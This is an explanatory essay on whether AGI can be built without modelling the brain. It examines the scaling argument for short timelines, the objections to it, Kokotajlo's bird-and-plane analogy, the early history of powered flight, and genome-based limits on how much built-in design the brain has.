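# Forecasting AGI without modelling the brain: the arguments for short timelines and the objections to them

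## What does it mean to forecast AGI without modelling the brain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a capable human can. The human brain is so far the only clear example of something with that range of abilities, and neuroscientists cannot yet explain how it produces them. AGI might still be built before they can.

Some forecasters hold that engineers can build AGI without understanding or copying the brain's structures, and many of them also expect AGI soon. Their case tends to combine three separate claims: that an AI system does not need brain-level detail, that little design work remains, and that AGI is therefore near. Someone could accept the first and still think AGI is fifty years away.

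### Networks, training and compute

The forecasts mostly concern artificial neural networks, which are large sets of simple nodes joined by connections of varying strength. Each node holds a number. To calculate a node's number, the computer multiplies the number in each node that feeds into it by the strength of the connection, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. The connection strengths, called weights, make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input.

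A network learns those numbers from examples, without a programmer choosing them. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), by Anna Davour, compares ordinary software to a recipe. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield worked with a network of 30 nodes and 435 connections, which had fewer than 500 parameters. Today's language models can have more than a trillion.

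Training does not change a system's architecture, which is the fixed design of its parts, their connections and its learning rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that most leading systems use the transformer, an architecture with an "attention" mechanism that picks out the most relevant parts of the input. A programmer can write a basic transformer in a few hundred lines of code. When forecasters argue about how much design work remains, they mean work on an architecture like this, not on the trillion parameters.

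A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need a little over three years to perform that many. Developers train models faster by running tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is a thousand times GPT-3's figure, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

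"Timelines" are estimates of how long AI will take to reach some milestone. Short timelines put AGI within years, or about a decade, of the date of the forecast. People who give different dates may be talking about different events, so it is important to ask which milestone a forecaster has in mind, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) is about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. He allows that sufficiently powerful research tools could have that effect without being AGI. Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on a "superhuman AI researcher". That milestone is reached roughly when a company would choose a research staff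 made up only of AIs over the best human researchers working without AI. Neither milestone is quite AGI, though people commonly treat a forecast of either as evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Four uses of the brain in a forecast

The most demanding use of the brain is whole brain emulation, which means reconstructing a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer model. This requires records of neural activity, a map of the wiring (connectomics) and hardware able to run the result. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys all three. Anyone who expects AGI by this route has to forecast progress in neuroscience and brain imaging as well as in computing.

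Borrowing principles from the brain is less demanding. Artificial neural networks began this way. In the 1940s, researchers started working on the mathematics of neurons and synapses, and the neuroscientist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. Network builders later turned his idea into a training rule. A researcher who thinks AGI needs another such principle, perhaps an undiscovered one about human memory, will base their AGI forecast on when they expect that discovery.

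A forecaster can also use the brain purely to estimate how much compute AGI will need. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a brain performs, multiplies by the number of seconds a person spends growing up, and treats the product as a guess at the compute needed to train AGI. This kind of estimate is called a biological anchor. Estimating the brain's operations takes some neuroscience, but the forecaster does not need to know what the operations achieve or how the brain organises them.

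Finally, a forecaster can leave the brain out altogether. They plot how AI systems have performed on some scale over several years, extend the curve, and find the date when it crosses a level that seems sufficient for AGI.

The case for AGI without brain modelling rests on these last two methods, the measure of compute and the performance curve. Its supporters can accept that neuroscience has already contributed to today's networks, but they doubt that AGI requires much more from it.

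Hans Moravec published a forecast based on the brain's computing power in 1988, and Ray Kurzweil followed with books in 1999 and 2005. Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors appeared in 2020 and Kokotajlo's essay in 2021. Forecasts based on performance trends became prominent in 2025, with the *AI 2027* scenario and measurements by Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In 2026, the AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April, Lifland and colleagues published their update on 10 November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November.

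Lifland and colleagues are at the early end of current forecasts. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the later ones come mainly from people who expect the present approach to fail.

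### The argument, premise by premise

Forecasters differ over details, but most of them rely on something like the following argument:

1. The size of a network and the amount of training it gets are the main determinants of what it can do.
2. Researchers can find the design details still missing by search, trial and ingenuity, without decoding the brain.
3. Size and training are growing fast.
4. Therefore, AGI is near.

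The closest thing to a source is a speech that Kokotajlo gives to an imagined optimist in his essay. The optimist says that size and training time are the "key variables" and that networks are rapidly getting bigger. His milestone is human-brain-human-lifetime (HBHL), the point at which developers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. After that, he thinks, the details should take no more than a few years. Kokotajlo himself is more cautious. He offers only weak evidence for the optimist's view, from the precedent of birds and planes, and admits in a footnote that he has not said why size and training time should be the key variables. Support for the first premise therefore has to come from elsewhere, mainly from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute.

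Kokotajlo does give reasons for the second premise. Researchers can search through designs as evolution did, but far more efficiently, and they can use ingenuity, including hints from biology. They can also add parameters and training time, which he thinks makes the search easier. More designs will then work, including crude ones, so researchers need fewer insights to find one. He does not claim that a failed design will start to work once it is enlarged. He calls the insight researchers still need "special sauce", and he regards the amount required as the biggest source of uncertainty about timelines.

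The evidence for the third premise is the most straightforward. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Better methods, known as algorithmic progress, have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

Forecasters who work from performance trends make the same argument less explicitly. Their version of the third premise is that measured performance is rising fast, and they use the claims about size and search as reasons to expect the rise to continue.

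However, the argument as stated is invalid, because the first two premises can both be true while the conclusion is false. Neither premise includes a date. Suppose that size and training determine capability, that researchers can find every missing detail without neuroscience, and that AGI will take a definite amount of training compute, *R*. If the largest training run today uses *C*, and the amount available grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is log(*R*/*C*) ÷ log(*g*). In the table, *C* is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the two values of *R* are arbitrary and purely illustrative.

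| Training compute AGI needs | Wait if growth is 10-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 years | 4.3 years | 17 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10 years | 14 years | 57 years |

Fivefold growth is the recent trend in physical compute. Tenfold growth adds algorithmic progress at the low end of the range that Bengio and colleagues give, and growth might slow to 1.5-fold if investors lost interest. Every figure in the table is calculated on the assumption that the first two premises are true, yet the wait ranges from three years to fifty-seven. A forecaster therefore needs both evidence of fast growth and an estimate of how far there is still to go. Biological anchors are an attempt to estimate that distance. A performance-trend forecaster sets it by choosing the level of performance that will count as AGI.

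The second premise also leaves open how long the search will take. Researchers may be able to find the missing design details without decoding the brain and still take forty years to do it. Evolution found the brain's design by search, without a theory of brains, but it needed millions of generations. The argument for short timelines therefore requires the stronger premise that researchers will find the details soon after they have enough size and training.

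### Where the objections fall

The most familiar objection, that the brain is complex and poorly understood, does not by itself contradict any of the premises. Kokotajlo argues that an objector who points to some property X of the brain has to show both that TAI probably needs X and that researchers will not work out X fairly quickly once they have the size and training time. An objection that meets both conditions directly challenges the stronger form of the second premise.

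Most lists of what current systems lack address only which capabilities AGI needs, not how long they will take to develop. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has named continual learning (the ability to go on learning from new experience after training), memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, and he thinks AGI requires solutions to them. He nevertheless expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). These positions are consistent if he believes the solutions are close. A sceptic who cites the same list needs a reason to think the solutions will take longer.

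Other critics dispute the first premise, arguing that size and training matter less than forecasters suppose. Some say developers will have to build in many inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some solutions over others before the learner has seen any data. A commentator whom Kokotajlo quotes says this view is common among academics with a background in neuroscience or cognitive science. If the biases have to come from studying the brain, the objection also challenges the second premise. Recent practice poses a milder challenge to the first. Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training (further refinement after the main training run) and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This amends the premise only modestly, since both methods still turn compute into capability, though some critics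 see it as a retreat from scaling.

Objections about chips, energy, data and money concern the third premise. Growing fivefold a year for five years would multiply training compute by roughly 3,000. Bengio and colleagues also cite forecasts that it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits, which is only three years' growth at the same rate. Cost may limit growth before physical constraints do. They estimate that computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million and expect $1–10 billion for the next generation, which companies may decline to pay if revenue disappoints. Someone could agree with the forecasters that AGI doesn't need the brain's design and still reject their dates because of the electricity supply.

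One can also accept that measured progress is fast but deny that it shows AGI to be near. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks which a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that forecasters who extend benchmark trends overestimate what AI can do in ordinary, messy work. Citing evidence from inside the companies, he reports that between June and October 2026 the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This is a serious challenge to the early forecasts, but it does not address them directly, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues say that the biggest single influence on their 2027 forecast was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

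## Does the brain's complexity count as evidence that AGI is far off?

In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo claims that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. He wrote the essay mainly to counter a common argument that AGI is not near because the brain is intricate and neuroscientists understand little of it. He argues that evolution would have given people a complex, mysterious and efficient brain whether or not a simple design could do the same work.

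### The argument between Shorty and Longs

The essay opens with two invented speakers who have the same argument twice, once about AI and once about flying machines in the late 1800s. Shorty expects giant neural networks to reach human-level AI because brains are giant neural networks. Longs replies that the two differ in several ways. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how each weight should change, whereas the brain probably uses something closer to Hebb's rule. A diagram of neurons and connection strengths may be too coarse to capture what the brain computes, since chemical processes inside neurons and the glial cells around them might also matter. Brains can also grow new neurons and put tissue to new uses after an injury.

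The nineteenth-century Longs lists matching objections about birds. Birds flap, but the proposed machines have propellers and fixed wings. A diagram of bones, muscles and wing surfaces leaves out the air that seeps between the feathers and the tiny eddies that a bird senses and corrects for. Birds also regrow lost feathers. Engineers built aeroplanes without reproducing any of this.

Shorty, the optimist, treats size and training time as the key variables for AI, and engine power and weight as the key variables for flight. Once engines match bird muscle in power for their weight, he expects a flying machine after a few years of working out the details. Longs doubts that anyone knows what the key variables are, and argues that nobody can explain how brains seem to learn from less data than artificial networks do, or how birds soar long distances without flapping and steer without crashing.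 Longs also considers "details" a huge understatement, because engineers might have to repeat something like evolution's search, training whole populations of brain-sized networks for a lifetime each.

The parallel is persuasive partly because readers already know how flight turned out. It shows that such a list can be accurate and still irrelevant. Whether the list about AI is also irrelevant depends on what sort of brain one should expect evolution to produce.

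### Why a complex brain is no surprise

Kokotajlo gives five reasons to think that the human brain would look the same as it does now even if TAI required only a simple network ten times the brain's size, trained for ten times as long.

People usually find evolved things hard to understand, even where a simple machine does the same job. Before the Wright brothers, observers watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon, but few realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. Aeroplanes have been flying for over a century, but according to a history of ornithopters (aircraft with flapping wings) that Kokotajlo also cites, nobody yet has a comprehensive aerodynamic theory of flapping.

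A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, restrict an animal's movement and be harder to fit through the birth canal. Compact modules and instincts that provide the same ability in less space therefore serve the animal better.

Learning from experience is also dangerous for an animal. One with a childhood ten times longer has far more chances to die from an accident or a predator before it reproduces, so inherited behaviour can be more useful than learned behaviour. A developer who wants more training data faces no comparable risk.

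Refinements to the brain's architecture, on the other hand, take almost no extra resources to evolve. Millions of individuals live and die over millions of generations anyway, and each is in effect a trial of a slightly different design.

An animal with a blank-slate brain might be highly capable and still leave few descendants, because nothing in its brain would direct its abilities towards reproduction. Kokotajlo suggests that most of the brain's built-in structure may exist to provide that direction and contribute little to capability.

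Some of these five reasons are stronger than others. The constraints on size and experience are concrete differences between an animal and a data centre. The suggestion about reproduction is a guess, and Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how much of the brain's structure it explains. But he needs only enough of the five to make a complex brain very likely in a world where AGI is easy. They are not evidence that AGI is easy, because he only supposes that a simple network suffices in order to see what would follow.

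### The argument in Bayesian form

Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but the claim is easy to express with Bayes' theorem. Let "easy" mean that a simple design at roughly the scale of the brain would be enough for AGI, and let "hard" mean that it would not. Seeing that the brain is complex changes the odds as follows:

odds of hard after = odds of hard before × P(complex brain | hard) ÷ P(complex brain | easy)

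The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the observation barely changes the probability that AGI is hard. The table uses illustrative figures for someone who starts with a 50% probability for that hypothesis and thinks a complex brain is 99% likely if AGI is hard.

| Chance of a complex brain if AGI is easy | Likelihood ratio | Probability that AGI is hard, afterwards |
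|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 50% | 1.98 | 66% |
| 20% | 4.95 | 83% |

Kokotajlo's five reasons support the top row. People who take the brain's complexity as evidence that AGI is far off are implicitly choosing a lower row, because they assume evolution would have found a simple brain if one were enough.

The same arithmetic shows the limits of his argument. Someone who begins at 90% for "hard" ends at 90.4%, so the argument removes one bad reason for their view but doesn't show that the view is wrong.

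A simple brain would have been much more informative than a complex one. On the figures in the top row, the chance of a simple brain is 5% if AGI is easy and 1% if AGI is hard, so finding one would have cut the probability of "hard" from 50% to 17%. A complex brain cannot shift the probability much because it was expected in either case.

A long list of puzzling features is weaker evidence than it would be if the features were independent. Twenty independent features, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, would have a combined ratio of about 2.2 and raise the probability of "hard" from 50% to about 69%. But once someone accepts that evolution produces intricate organs, the twentieth intricate feature is hardly more surprising than the nineteenth under either hypothesis, so it adds little evidence.

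Most of the evidence that would move the odds concerns artificial systems. Suppose that developers train a network ten times larger for ten times as long, and some ability that AGI requires fails to improve. If that failure had a 10% chance under "easy" and a 50% chance under "hard", it would raise the probability of "hard" from 50% to 83%. An improvement would lower it to 36%. Neuroscience could still contribute, because the brain could be complex in different ways, some of which fit "easy" better than others. A generic learning mechanism surrounded by instincts fits rather well, but a learning mechanism made up of many specialised parts, all necessary for general intelligence, would fit less well. Kokotajlo's argument applies to the bare observation that the brain is complicated, and much less to findings of that kind.

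### What an objection has to show

Kokotajlo allows that pointing to some property X of the brain can be a good argument that AGI is far off, provided that X is necessary for AGI and will take a long time to achieve.

An objection to short timelines can fail because the property it cites is unnecessary, or because that property would not take long to achieve. Flight supplies examples of both. Aeroplanes did not need to flap, soar, take off from rough ground or match a bird's energy efficiency, so an objection based on any of these would have been mistaken. They did need to be controlled in the air, but according to Kokotajlo, someone who predicted a long delay for that reason in 1895 would still have been wrong, because control turned out not to be difficult enough to cause one. He suggests that sample efficiency might be both necessary for AGI and difficult enough to delay it, although he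 does not accept this objection yet.

The probabilities of the two conditions multiply. Someone who gives a 60% chance that X is necessary, and a 50% chance that it will be slow to arrive if it is necessary, should give a 30% chance that X delays TAI. People who argue that TAI is far off because AI lacks some ability often defend the first probability at length and assume that the second is near 100%.

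But the test considers one property at a time, and this favours the optimist. A sceptic may be unsure about every item on a list and still be confident that at least one will cause a long delay. If five properties each have an independent 30% chance of doing so, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. At 5% each, the chance is 23%. Independence is again doubtful, since researchers who are good at finding one missing piece will probably be good at finding others. Still, showing that each item probably won't cause a long delay doesn't show that none will, so the optimist needs a general reason to expect that missing pieces will arrive quickly.

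### Does more scale make the design problem easier?

Kokotajlo's general reason is that compute can substitute for insight. For example, researchers can search for a good design by training many candidates and keeping the best. A thousand trials of a brain-sized network take a thousand times the compute of one, but researchers can use less by searching among small networks, if what they learn there carries over to large ones.

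He puts more weight on the other way, increasing the key variables until the problem becomes easier. If engines were a hundred times more powerful for their weight, people could fly in extremely simple, inefficient machines. For AI, he suggests trying at the scale of the brain and, if the problem is too hard, multiplying both the parameter count and the training time by ten and trying again.

Increasing scale raises the proportion of possible designs that work. If one design in 10,000 works at a given scale and one in 100 works at the next, a researcher who picks designs at random will need about 100 attempts on average instead of 10,000. Most designs still fail, and the approach does not rely on enlarging a failed design. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have stayed on the ground even with a hundred times the power.

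Trying again with a larger model takes time, though. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training needs about a hundred times the compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, developers wait nearly three years for each retry. Three retries would take a millionfold increase in compute and almost nine years. So someone can agree that scale makes design easier and still expect AGI to be well over a decade away.

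It is also unclear that scale can provide every missing property. Kokotajlo illustrated his point with a U-shaped craft that has rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity. He has since acknowledged that the low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft. The mistake matters more than he seems to think, because flying requires balance, which extra engine power does not provide. If AGI similarly depends on something that extra compute does not provide, enlarging networks will not make it much easier to find.

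### What the history of flight supports

Kokotajlo's evidence from aviation is a graph of engines' power-to-weight ratios over time, with a bar marking the ratio of bird muscle. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched that ratio. He concludes that the Wright brothers' ideas and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

He had guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable before he looked at any figures, which counts in his favour. But the prediction was only partly blind, because halfway through his first draft he checked that the Wrights' engine had a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle. Only later did he hire an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the rest of the data.

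The essay's appendix lists several gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find power or weight figures for many engines. Most of the steam data use the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses the engine might be half of that, so those points should be somewhat higher. The figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that corrections would change the overall picture, and a factor of two probably wouldn't. A bigger limitation is that the graph shows a single case, the invention of the aeroplane. Knowledge of wings and gliding was improving during the same decades as engines, so we cannot tell from the timing how much each contributed.

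A better test is the rival project of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*, he spent much of a $50,000 grant from Congress on an engine that Stephen Balzer designed and Charles Manly rebuilt. In March 1903 Manly reported that the "engine proper" weighed 120 pounds and gave 52 horsepower. Langley's full-size aircraft, the Great Aerodrome, crashed into the Potomac on 7 October and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

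The Wrights' engine was far worse by this measure. Leonard Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), says it produced about 12 horsepower during the first flight and weighed 140 to 180 pounds. According to *Wright Engines & Props*, the higher weight includes water and oil, which Manly's figure apparently does not. Because of this mismatch, the table also includes a figure more favorable to the Wrights, based on their engine's lowest weight and highest recorded power. Fewer pounds per horsepower is better.

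| Engine | Power | Weight | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrights' minimum requirement | 8 hp | 200 lb | 25 |
| Wrights' engine at the first flight | 12 hp | 180 lb | 15 |
| Wrights' engine, most favourable figures | 16 hp | 140 lb | 8.8 |
| Langley's engine, March 1903 | 52 hp | 120 lb | 2.3 |

Langley's engine produced about six and a half times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine on the ordinary figures, and nearly four times as much on the figures most favorable to the Wrights. Google Arts & Culture gives a similar value for Langley's engine, 2.4 pounds per horsepower, and reports that no engine had a better ratio until 1906.

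Langley lost despite having the better engine. He had flown unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896, one of them for 4,200 feet, and he believed that a larger copy would carry a man. *Langley Aerodrome A*, a page that reproduces text from the National Air and Space Museum, calls this a grave error, because the models' aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-size machine, and says his main concern was the engine. The Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* gives a more charitable explanation, that the aircraft fouled its launcher both times. If so, the crashes are weaker evidence against the design itself. On either explanation, having plenty of the key variable was not enough. Kokotajlo warns against enlarging a design that has failed, but he does not discuss the possibility, shown by the Air and Space Museum's account, that a design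 can work as a small model and still fail when enlarged.

The Wrights had worked in the opposite order. Hobbs writes that they had correctly identified control as the basic problem of flight and regarded the engine as secondary. They experimented with gliders, which are powered by gravity, and studied wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They started on the engine only shortly before Christmas 1902, after settling the airframe's characteristics, and had it running about two months later. NASA's *Powered Aircraft* likewise treats the powered machine as a development of their successful 1902 glider. They therefore made their main advance in control without an engine, so surplus power cannot have made it easier.

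None of this refutes the claim about the decade. Kokotajlo can agree that Langley lacked insight and point out that both teams reached the testing stage in the same year. The harder question is when engines became good enough. In his 1901 lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright already counted wings and engines as solved "to a certain extent", and balance and steering as the remaining problem. Hobbs quotes him as saying that several builders had made motors of 9 pounds per horsepower, which is lighter for its power than the engine he and his brother flew with. Wilbur also mentioned an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself off the ground and then crashed because its operators could not balance or steer it. One printing of the lecture dates this to 1893, and the machine was presumably the steam-powered one Hiram Maxim tested that decade. On this evidence, engines could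 lift a large machine ten years before anyone could fly one properly.

Some evidence also supports a later date. *1903 Engine* reports that the Wrights surveyed the car market and found no engine that met even their modest requirement. Hobbs cautions that engine builders at the time seldom verified the power they advertised, so Wilbur may have been too optimistic about other builders' engines.

The power an aircraft needs depends on how well the rest of it is designed. The Wrights tested their propellers in a wind tunnel, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes the resulting 90 pounds of thrust as just enough to take off, fly and land. A cruder aircraft would have needed a better engine and might have had to wait for one, though perhaps not for long, since Langley had an engine several times better in 1903 and others matched it from 1906. Engines were improving so fast that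 even a large difference in design quality would have changed the date of powered flight by only a few years, which is probably the best argument for Kokotajlo's view that insight did not determine the decade.

The precedent therefore gives reasonable support for a rough date, accurate to about a decade, but is of limited help in judging whether AGI will arrive in three years or fifteen.

### Birds as a source of ideas, and other comparisons

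Aviation is also a poor precedent for ignoring biology entirely. Kokotajlo had heard from a friend that the Wright brothers got some of their insights from watching birds. Early designers copied the wing but not the feathers or the flapping. The example supports borrowing a few principles from nature and ignoring the detail, which is compatible with the view that AI still needs another principle or two from the brain.

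Kokotajlo regards the precedent of flight as only weak evidence. He would like a more thorough study of cases in which people set out to design something with an obvious biological analogue. He thinks that if flight proved typical of these cases, that would be strong evidence for short timelines.

As with the aeroplane, engineers did not have to copy the biological mechanism to build cars, cameras or solar panels. Cars have wheels instead of legs, cameras form images without a retina, and solar panels collect energy from sunlight without the chemistry of a leaf. But these examples are much less useful for predicting when a machine will arrive, because it is hard to name a single variable for cameras or cars that reached the biological level shortly before the machine became practical. *Moore's Law*, a wiki page on an Astral Codex Ten post, makes the objection more sharply, arguing that although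 telescopes and eyes both form images with lenses, they differ by so many orders of magnitude that comparing them is pointless. If machines usually differ this much from their natural counterparts, the near-match between the Wrights' engine and bird muscle was partly luck.

A list like this one also has survivorship bias, because the machines that come to mind are the ones somebody managed to build. Living cells copy themselves from raw materials, and no engineer has made a general-purpose machine that does the same at that scale. Chipmakers can already pattern matter very finely, but even finer fabrication would not by itself show them what to build. In this case, the cell's complexity does seem to reflect the difficulty of the task. Nuclear fusion is another discouraging comparison, although an imperfect one because a star is a simple object. Fusion power stations have still taken far longer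 than their early promoters hoped.

AI has an advantage over these harder cases because a candidate network design is a program, which researchers can run, test and change on the computers they already have. Kokotajlo relies on this when he defends his claim about search, and it is a better reason for optimism than the history of aviation. Still, researchers can't tell from this how many designs they will have to try. Flight may also be relatively easy to find by any search, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once.

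## How much built-in design does a general learner need?

People inherit part of the design of their brains and learn the rest from experience. If the inherited part is small, researchers may have little left to discover before they can build a general learner. The simplest reason to think it is small is that it has to fit in the human genome.

### The genome as a limit on the design

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries at most 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Slightly higher counts of base pairs give 800 million. Much of this is repetition. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil removed the redundancy and estimated that 23 million bytes of useful information remained, which he noted was less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 he had raised the figure to 50 million. He assigned 25 million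 of those bytes to the brain and equated them with about a million lines of code.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated how much information a full wiring diagram would need. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Specifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a list of all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By the same method, the whole wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections would take about 7 kilobytes, which a genome could hold. In a mammal, the genome can only encode rules for wiring the brain, which apply repeatedly as the brain grows.

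Kurzweil's compression is optimistic, but the argument hardly depends on it, because even the genome's full 800 million bytes is tiny compared with the brain's wiring diagram. Even the compressed figure is large compared with the designs that AI developers use. The code for a basic transformer takes a few hundred lines, or perhaps 20 kilobytes, and Kurzweil's 25 million bytes for the brain is over a thousand times as much. The genome therefore has room for a far more elaborate learner than a transformer. This is only an upper limit, and the information that specifies the learner could be much smaller, since a lot of the brain's share must go on keeping neurons alive and on functions such as breathing.

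Kurzweil thought neuroscience was still necessary despite his calculation. He expected engineers to reverse-engineer hundreds of brain regions, each with its own methods, and thought the software would take until about 2030.

### Does development add to the design?

The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), rejected the premise of Kurzweil's calculation, arguing that the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic, not the brain's design. In his account, a brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. Myers estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes, yet biologists had to do experiments to learn how it works with other proteins to regulate cell growth. He concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development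 to get a brain out of the genome.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He claimed only that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), answered that no brain exists without interacting with its environment. To develop, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation, the language areas need exposure to language, and the motor system needs to work against gravity.

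Information theory settles part of this dispute. A complete description of a brain has to include everything that helped to determine it, so the limit becomes:

information in the brain ≤ genome + rest of the fertilised egg + laws of physics + chance events + experience

Complicated interactions add nothing to the right-hand side. Protein folding is very hard to calculate, but it adds no information if the protein's sequence and surroundings determine the result. The egg's machinery probably adds little, because the genome encodes most of its parts. Chance events add detail, but people whose brains differ in such details can all think, so a designer should not need to copy them. Experience adds an enormous amount, as Novella says, but in an artificial system it corresponds to training data, which developers have to supply anyway. His point matters most if a general learner needs experience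 that is hard to supply, such as life in a body.

Myers still has a good point about usefulness. The length of a description depends on the language, and the genome is short in a language whose basic operations are chemical. A programmer could in principle write down the laws of physics, add the genome and an egg, and run the simulation, but no existing computer could finish it. So we can infer from the genome's size that a short program for a brain exists, but not that any short program would run at a practical speed. To write a program that does, researchers need a description of what the brain computes, and the genome's size doesn't limit how long that description might be.

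Romain Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), objects to the comparison with programming. He argues that the genome specifies proteins and constrains development but contains no map of the brain, even at the level of its main areas. A programmer writes instructions with a goal in mind, whereas evolution selects among random changes that are mostly unspecific. A mutation might make the brain bigger or fold it differently, but it won't add a connection between two chosen neurons. Brette therefore calls the idea of evolution as a programmer "intelligent design, not Darwinism". This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could read the genome as source code, but the limit still stands because the inequality doesn't depend on regarding the genome as a program.

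### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers the problem of the impractical chemical description by arguing that evolution may carry out a simple function in a bizarre way. About thirty neurons in the stomach system of crustaceans produce a rhythm, and after decades of work biologists still cannot fully explain how. A programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of Python. Byrnes also describes an electronic circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s. It seems to have relied on stray electrical effects, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. An engineer could achieve the same function without relying on such effects.

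Byrnes applies this mainly to the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. He thinks its job is to predict what will happen and choose actions that bring reward, so any useful part of it should help with that job for a reason people can understand. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may have survived because it helped in 500 situations and did harm in 499 others. He expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the entire nervous system of a 100-neuron worm, because researchers know which human abilities they want to explain.

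But the crustacean rhythm is an example that favours the argument, because biologists knew what the circuit did before they tried to explain it, and programmers already knew how to do the same thing. "Predict and choose rewarding actions" describes the neocortex's task but doesn't give an algorithm for it. Byrnes's argument is a strong reason to ignore most cellular detail, but a much weaker reason to think the algorithm will be easy to find.

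In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes says he believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack, though he accepts that it is hard to find. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. But nobody knows how the cortex works, and after decades of research and billions of dollars, dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another. Byrnes compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians have failed to prove it despite a million-dollar prize, but if someone finds a proof, it might look elegant.

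An algorithm can be short and still hard to find. There are 2ⁿ programs of *n* bits, which makes a missing idea of only 1,000 bits, less than a short paragraph of text, one of about 10³⁰¹ candidates. Nobody could try them all, so success depends on how many of them work and on whether a partly correct version performs well enough to show researchers that they are getting closer. We can't infer either from the size of the genome.

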